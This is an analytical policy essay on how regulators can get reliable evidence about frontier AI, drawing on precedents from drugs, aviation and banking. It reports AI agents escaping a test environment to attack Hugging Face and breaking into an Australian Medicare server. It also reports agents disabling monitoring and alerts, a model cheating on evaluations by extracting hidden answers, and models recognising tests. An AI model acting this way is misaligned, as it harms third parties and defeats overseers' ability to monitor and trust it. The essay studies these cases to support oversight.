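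US law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something important, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law also covers deliberate schemes to conceal facts, but generally not silence when there is no duty to speak. A regulator can therefore make the law more useful by asking specific questions. If the FAA had asked whether any test pilot had taken longer than four seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation, Boeing would have had to disclose the simulator result, refuse to answer or risk making a false statement.

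The question would also have had to reach someone who knew the answer, because an uninformed manager could have answered wrongly without lying. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. Requiring a similar certification for safety submissions would give executives a reason to question the engineers before signing.

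## What governments know about frontier AI and who supplies it

Penalties for false safety submissions only help if companies have to submit something. Drug companies do, because they need the FDA's approval, but a US developer can release a frontier AI model without any agency's approval. It can also use a model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Officials therefore rely mainly on what developers choose to publish or show them and, to a lesser extent, on what recent laws require developers to disclose.

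The table applies the five steps of producing evidence to frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Step | Who does most of it | What governments add |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Developer, which also sets its own risk thresholds | US and British institutes design some tests |
| Running it | Developer | The institutes test models that developers let them use |
| Analysing it | Developer, partly with its own AI models | The institutes analyse their own tests |
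| Reporting it | Developer | The EU and some US states require certain reports |
| Checking it | Outside groups that the developer invites | The European Commission has had powers to check since August 2026 |

Government agencies check companies' evidence in aviation, medicine and banking, but a frontier AI developer often chooses who reviews its evidence and how much of it those reviewers see.

### Developers' own figures

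Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, and risk reports, in which they argue that the risks from their models are acceptable. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, an independent non-profit, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

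Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that calculation without the records, and a small bias in the ratings would matter. If only 20% of the work belonged at AL4, the figure would still be 26% if the model wrongly rated one in 13 of the other tasks as AL4. But the same bias would have produced a figure of about 8% in February. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, most of the rise is probably real, though more tasks may now be close to the AL4 boundary. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the work. The 94% figure for delegated aircraft certification has the same problem.

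According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for measuring how much of their R&D work AI leads, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic suggested other developers could produce the same index with outside validation.

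Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main internal platform. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in August, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic's own staff therefore depend heavily on AI models to learn what other AI models are doing.

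OpenAI said in September that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six such reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

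*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of measures. One is the share of research spending that goes on capital, which should rise if computers take over researchers' work. An auditor could check that share against a company's accounts more easily than they could re-rate thousands of tasks.

A developer's argument can also be weak even if its figures are right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence of the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially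 before automating all of it.

### Tests on access that developers grant

Two government bodies test frontier models, often before release: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

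This access can go well beyond what a customer gets. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer during a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

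Such tests help officials judge what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They show much less about how fast a company is developing its next model, because most of that evidence is in the company's internal records. METR obtained some of those records from Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

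METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that people still led the research, with help from AI. METR had criticised the February report for overlooking this kind of speed-up, before full automation.

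METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other unpublished data. The public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Officials who had only the public report could not have detected this understatement.

Readers of METR's own report face a similar problem, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

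The second reason is serious, but it is an argument against publishing the evidence, not against showing it to a government. The FDA and bank examiners already see confidential data.

METR does not accept payment for its work, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that affected Gujarat's pollution auditors. But it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back.

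### Measurements that outsiders can make alone

Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), outsiders can also run it on their own computers. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025, so it did not need the company's cooperation.

Released models, however, are a poor guide to what a developer has internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's report, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had kept a steady pace apart from one jump. The acceleration became much clearer when METR added the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.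 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

The victims of an incident may have better evidence than any benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's records were a source of data independent of OpenAI, but victims can supply such data only if they notice the attack.

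### Legal powers to demand information

Several laws now require developers to report some of what they know. The table compares three of them with the voluntary accord the White House announced in September 2026.

| Measure | What is compulsory | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and answer the Commission's requests | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
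| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
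| White House Accord | Nothing | An outside auditor, by agreement | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, ask for access to source code, and fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. It has since made its first requests. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. To use these powers well, the Commission still has to know what to ask for. The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

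California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. But the developer writes the summaries, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to check them. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which gives the state some chance of learning what a summary left out.

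Illinois's SB 315 will also require outside audits starting in 2028. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that their value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No one can enforce these promises in court, but they may have had some effect. When OpenAI named four outside groups that would assess its models in November, it cited its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

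### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Australian government did not find out for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

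The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare website's server, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

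OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian government on September 10, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

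One reason the information was late may be that OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. If so, a duty to report known incidents would have made no difference during that time. Earlier detection would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

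OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the government, and a legal deadline could have shortened that delay. The government was largely responsible for the final nine days, though OpenAI could have chosen a better address. An official contact point for AI incidents, with someone on duty to read messages, would have helped.

California's reporting law, SB 53, would probably not have covered the breach. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and reports go to California rather than to the foreign government affected. Australia plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

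### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also cites the access to Australian government data.

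Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which let him demand evidence beyond the company's routine reports.

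The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. He cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If so, OpenAI's records may be incomplete, and a regulator could undercount violations even if the company handed over everything.

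OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

The state makes two claims, one under its law on unfair business practices and one for public nuisance. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

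## Would checks on tests and data work for frontier AI?

Even if a court gave California every record OpenAI holds, officials would still have to work out what they implied about risk. The FDA can do this for a drug because it has agreed measures of benefit, advance notice of trials and ways to count side effects after approval. Bank supervisors can fall back on the leverage ratio when a risk model is wrong. These safeguards worked under particular conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

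*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the fullest account of the mismatch. It examines approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This suits drugs because a molecule stays the same from trial to pharmacy, the regulator knows which companies are running trials, and most possible harms, such as liver damage, are familiar and common enough for statistics to be useful.

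An AI model is harder to assess. Customers can change its behaviour by training it further or connecting it to other software, so the version in use may differ from the one tested. Nobody has a list of catastrophic harms with a probability for each. Carpenter and Ezell think this gap and the difficulty of enforcing the rules may be the greatest obstacles. Testers can also look only for dangers they have thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

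Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. US drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them. Carpenter (2024) suggested in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments less risky.

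Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the drawback that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough. Karnofsky (2025) similarly argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that if we wait for rigorous evidence, the risk may already be too high by the time anyone understands it well.

### Agreeing on an outcome measure

Pre-specification works for drugs because the company and the FDA can agree in advance on what counts as success. Biogen had to explain away the failure of one Aduhelm trial because it had already committed to a particular dementia score. AI evaluators can also fix a scoring rule in advance, but they may not trust the result.

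METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

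| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so the first figure was in effect the pre-specified result. But METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR, an independent evaluator, was therefore relying partly on industry-supplied data after its own test had failed. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers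 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The right score depends on the question. A company that wants reliable software should count cheating as failure. A regulator that wants to know whether a model could break out of a secure environment might count some of the same behaviour as evidence that it could. Regulators could ask for both scores, as long as they decide beforehand which one they will use for which question.

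### Two scores for the same model

The software that connects a model to a test can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, each from a different set-up. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's reasoning between steps and condense long histories.

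| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both sets of results are legitimate. The standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what Astra can do with the features its developer designed for it. But with two sets, it is easy to compare the wrong scores. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% in that set-up.

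OpenAI had objected to the standard set-up in July, after Sol scored poorly on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. This resembles a post hoc analysis, because the developer changed the conditions after a disappointing result. Unlike Biogen's explanation for its failed trial, however, OpenAI's explanation was soon supported by a new test, in which ARC Prize itself found that the settings had a large effect on Astra.

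A drug company wants its trial to show a large benefit, but an AI developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities if a score above a certain level would bring restrictions. Testing the model with only a basic set-up could then understate the risk without anyone reporting a false figure. A regulator could require results from several set-ups, including the strongest one the developer has, and base its decision on the highest score.

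Regulators could also afford to run many of these tests themselves. Each of ARC Prize's runs on Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while the drug trials that the FDA requires cost tens of millions or more. The argument that only the company can pay for testing is much weaker for AI. Repeating tests would also help with selective reporting. This is easier in AI because a developer can run a test privately on its own computers, while a drug trial is hard to hide because it involves clinics and patients. The regulator would still need access to the model, and some tests will remain expensive, such as trials of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous laboratory work.

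### Tests that stop being useful

The FDA can use the same measure of dementia for many years, but AI tests quickly stop being useful. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to each other, and to the highest achievable score, to tell the models apart. They examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

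The exact number is uncertain because it depends on how much of a gap between models' scores could be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues treated a benchmark with 10,000 questions as though it had 100, so that a few very large benchmarks would not distort the results. When they counted every question, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. They also found that keeping the test questions private did little to prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated.

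A test can lose precision before every model gets full marks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can complete and some it cannot. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. If a law had imposed extra duties on models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it applied to Opus 4.6.

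Evaluators can write harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of November 2026, warns in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models may take longer to saturate tasks like this, but people have to mark them, which is slower than automatic scoring and leaves more room for disagreement.

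A benchmark is also a surrogate endpoint, since regulators care about what a model can do outside the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run its models. Four months earlier, METR's lowest estimate for Sol was a 50% success rate on 11.3-hour tasks. The OpenAI and METR figures come from different tasks and methods, but the gap suggests that results on clearly defined test problems overstate how well AI does ordinary research.

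Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws that conclusion from data published by OpenAI and Google, and urges forecasters to rely on evidence from real work. He is probably right that such evidence is a better guide to usefulness. But developers collect and select it, and Naam could make little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not published enough detail. Regulators who followed his advice without powers to inspect the underlying records would depend more on developers than they do when they use benchmarks.

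### Models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and may behave differently during it than in ordinary use. This undermines the comparison with drugs and aircraft, which cannot recognise a test. A flight test may leave out important conditions, as Boeing's did, but an aircraft responds to the same conditions in the same way whether it is being tested or in service.

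Running more tests gives much less reassurance when a model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognised no tests, it would have about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 of them without misbehaving. If it recognised 90% of them, only 100 could reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance would be about 37%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI could detect and report such problems. A later model that showed much less misbehaviour might be safer, or might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ordinary testing before release could not tell which was true, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

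Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers could measure the cars without Volkswagen's help, but most records of how an AI model behaves in use belong to its developer.

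### Counting harms after release

Sentinel can measure how common a side effect is because its records include patients who took a drug without being harmed. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need harms it can count, a way to tell whether a particular model caused them, and a figure for how much people used the model.

Incident reports give the number of incidents but not the number of runs, so they can't show how often incidents occur. OpenAI reportedly disclosed 80 losses of control to California. That would be one in every 1,250 runs if there were 100,000 runs, but one in every 12.5 million if there were a billion. OpenAI's usage logs could establish the actual rate, but California would have to get them from OpenAI. The company has said that AI laboratories should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A legal duty to report would make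 such figures easier to compare, but developers would still produce them.

Reports from different users can also be difficult to combine. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they took the same drug. Two businesses may use the same AI model with different tools and instructions, so a failure at one may reveal little about the risk at the other. Based on medicine's decades of experience with side-effect reports, Carpenter and Ezell expect standard methods to take considerable time and investment.

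Tracing an attack to a model may also depend on the developer. Hugging Face noticed the July attack by itself, but OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Other harms may go unreported, since a criminal who used a model to plan an attack has no reason to come forward.

A regulator could copy Sentinel's design by sending the same query to every developer. It might ask how many times per million runs an agent tried to enter a system it had no permission to use. Developers would run the query on their own logs and return only totals, which would protect users' privacy. But developers would be reporting on themselves, whereas Sentinel gets its answers from insurers. Businesses that use AI agents also keep some logs, and a regulator could check developers' answers against those.

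Even accurate counts of incidents offer limited protection when a single incident could be catastrophic. If agents complete a million similar tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million (at 95% confidence). At 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 30 serious incidents daily. Harms inside a developer are even harder to count. For example, if an agent switches off the company's monitoring, there may be no outside victim to notice and no complete record for a regulator to search.

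The best response is to count warning signs as well as disasters. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses, and the equivalents for AI include an agent leaving its test environment, disabling an alert or concealing what it did. These events are more common than catastrophes and could reveal a worsening trend in time to prevent one. But the reports help only if somebody looks for the trend and acts on it, which the FAA failed to do before the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport.

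### Training compute as a backstop

A backstop needs a simple measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. The leverage ratio for banks uses total assets. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶.

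Training compute is in one way easier to check than banks' accounts, because a large training run requires a data centre that another company may own. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that computing providers may be able to detect training runs that developers do not report. A provider's records would then give regulators a source of data independent of the developer, unless the developer owns the data centre.

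These thresholds are weaker than the leverage ratio because they do not limit training. A bank that falls below the minimum ratio has to raise capital or shrink, while a developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties but can carry on training. To make compute a backstop, a government would have to prohibit training runs above the threshold or require permission for them.

The main objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below California's threshold. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported that recent improvements had come largely without larger training runs. Over that year, the best score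 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to about 25%.

METR's review of Anthropic's internal data supports the same conclusion. Infobae reports that METR was confident the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models had not come from faster growth in computing power. Even if Anthropic's largest models stayed above a threshold throughout such a period, a regulator watching only their training compute would not have noticed that progress had sped up.

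Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Its training compute was the same each time. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages, but it does not count the compute a model uses while working on a task.

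The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects that risk depends heavily on where people use a system. A small model that controls equipment in a hospital could do more harm than a much larger one that drafts advertisements. The leverage ratio has a similar flaw because it also ignores risk. The institute also notes that the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 US executive order was just above the largest model then in use, so it exempted every existing system.

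Banks' experience suggests using a crude measure alongside more detailed ones. A compute threshold can identify developers that need scrutiny, even though it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are. Regulators could lower it as training becomes more efficient, though each reduction would cover smaller companies with less capacity to comply. They could also add a second trigger based on test results, so that a small model with alarming capabilities would face the same scrutiny as a large one. The compute threshold would still be useful when test results looked reassuring, because a developer can choose a test that makes its model look weak more easily than it can hide a data centre.

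## Would outside examiners, auditors and approval powers work for frontier AI?

A regulator that suspects a developer of choosing an easy test could send someone into the company to see what other tests it ran. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began letting outside evaluators in. No government employs these embedded evaluators, and they cannot stop a release. The same five questions apply to them as to pollution auditors and bank examiners: who chooses them, who pays them, what they may see, who may publish, and what they would lose by reporting a harsh finding.

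Outside evaluators used to get a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

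### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators on September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had let in six METR employees. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

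On November 16 OpenAI named four organisations with narrower tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor training.

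| Evaluator | Chosen by | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | From October 2026 | None | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, data and periods; employees OpenAI has approved | Four months | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
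| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | Unclear | None | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | A few models and selected safety tests | Six weeks from early December | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
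| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

The developer chose the evaluator in every case, as the factories did in Gujarat's old audit system. Payment is less of a problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of a separate evaluation project. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that this work has no settled funding system. Clubic reports that Anthropic would eventually like the state or a dedicated fund to pay, which would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat trial.

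An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the first need its approval to publish, those in the second can publish subject to redactions, and those in the third, so far only METR, also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, and Anthropic will consider promoting it after SecureBio reviews a chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic has good reason to check that a new partner can keep secrets, but the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company.

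Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, say that METR is not really independent because it comes from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic. Shared views can make an examiner too trusting. METR has nevertheless reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating.

### What the evaluators may publish

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The conflict is hard to avoid, because information about how a company trains its models can be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the risk.

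On October 14, METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, METR said its report on Anthropic would describe the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

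METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how openness about redactions can help readers. Anthropic could redact more of this report than the narrow categories it had described in October would have allowed, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August. Even with most of the key evidence removed, METR could give its main conclusions about risk, disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing. But they cannot check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

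OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

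Apollo faces a different limit, on what it can publish. If an employee tells its researchers that an agent switched off a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. Readers might then assume the worst, as in the unravelling argument, but OpenAI could have refused for an innocent reason such as confidentiality. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

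### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Altman said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", and many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive.

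OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

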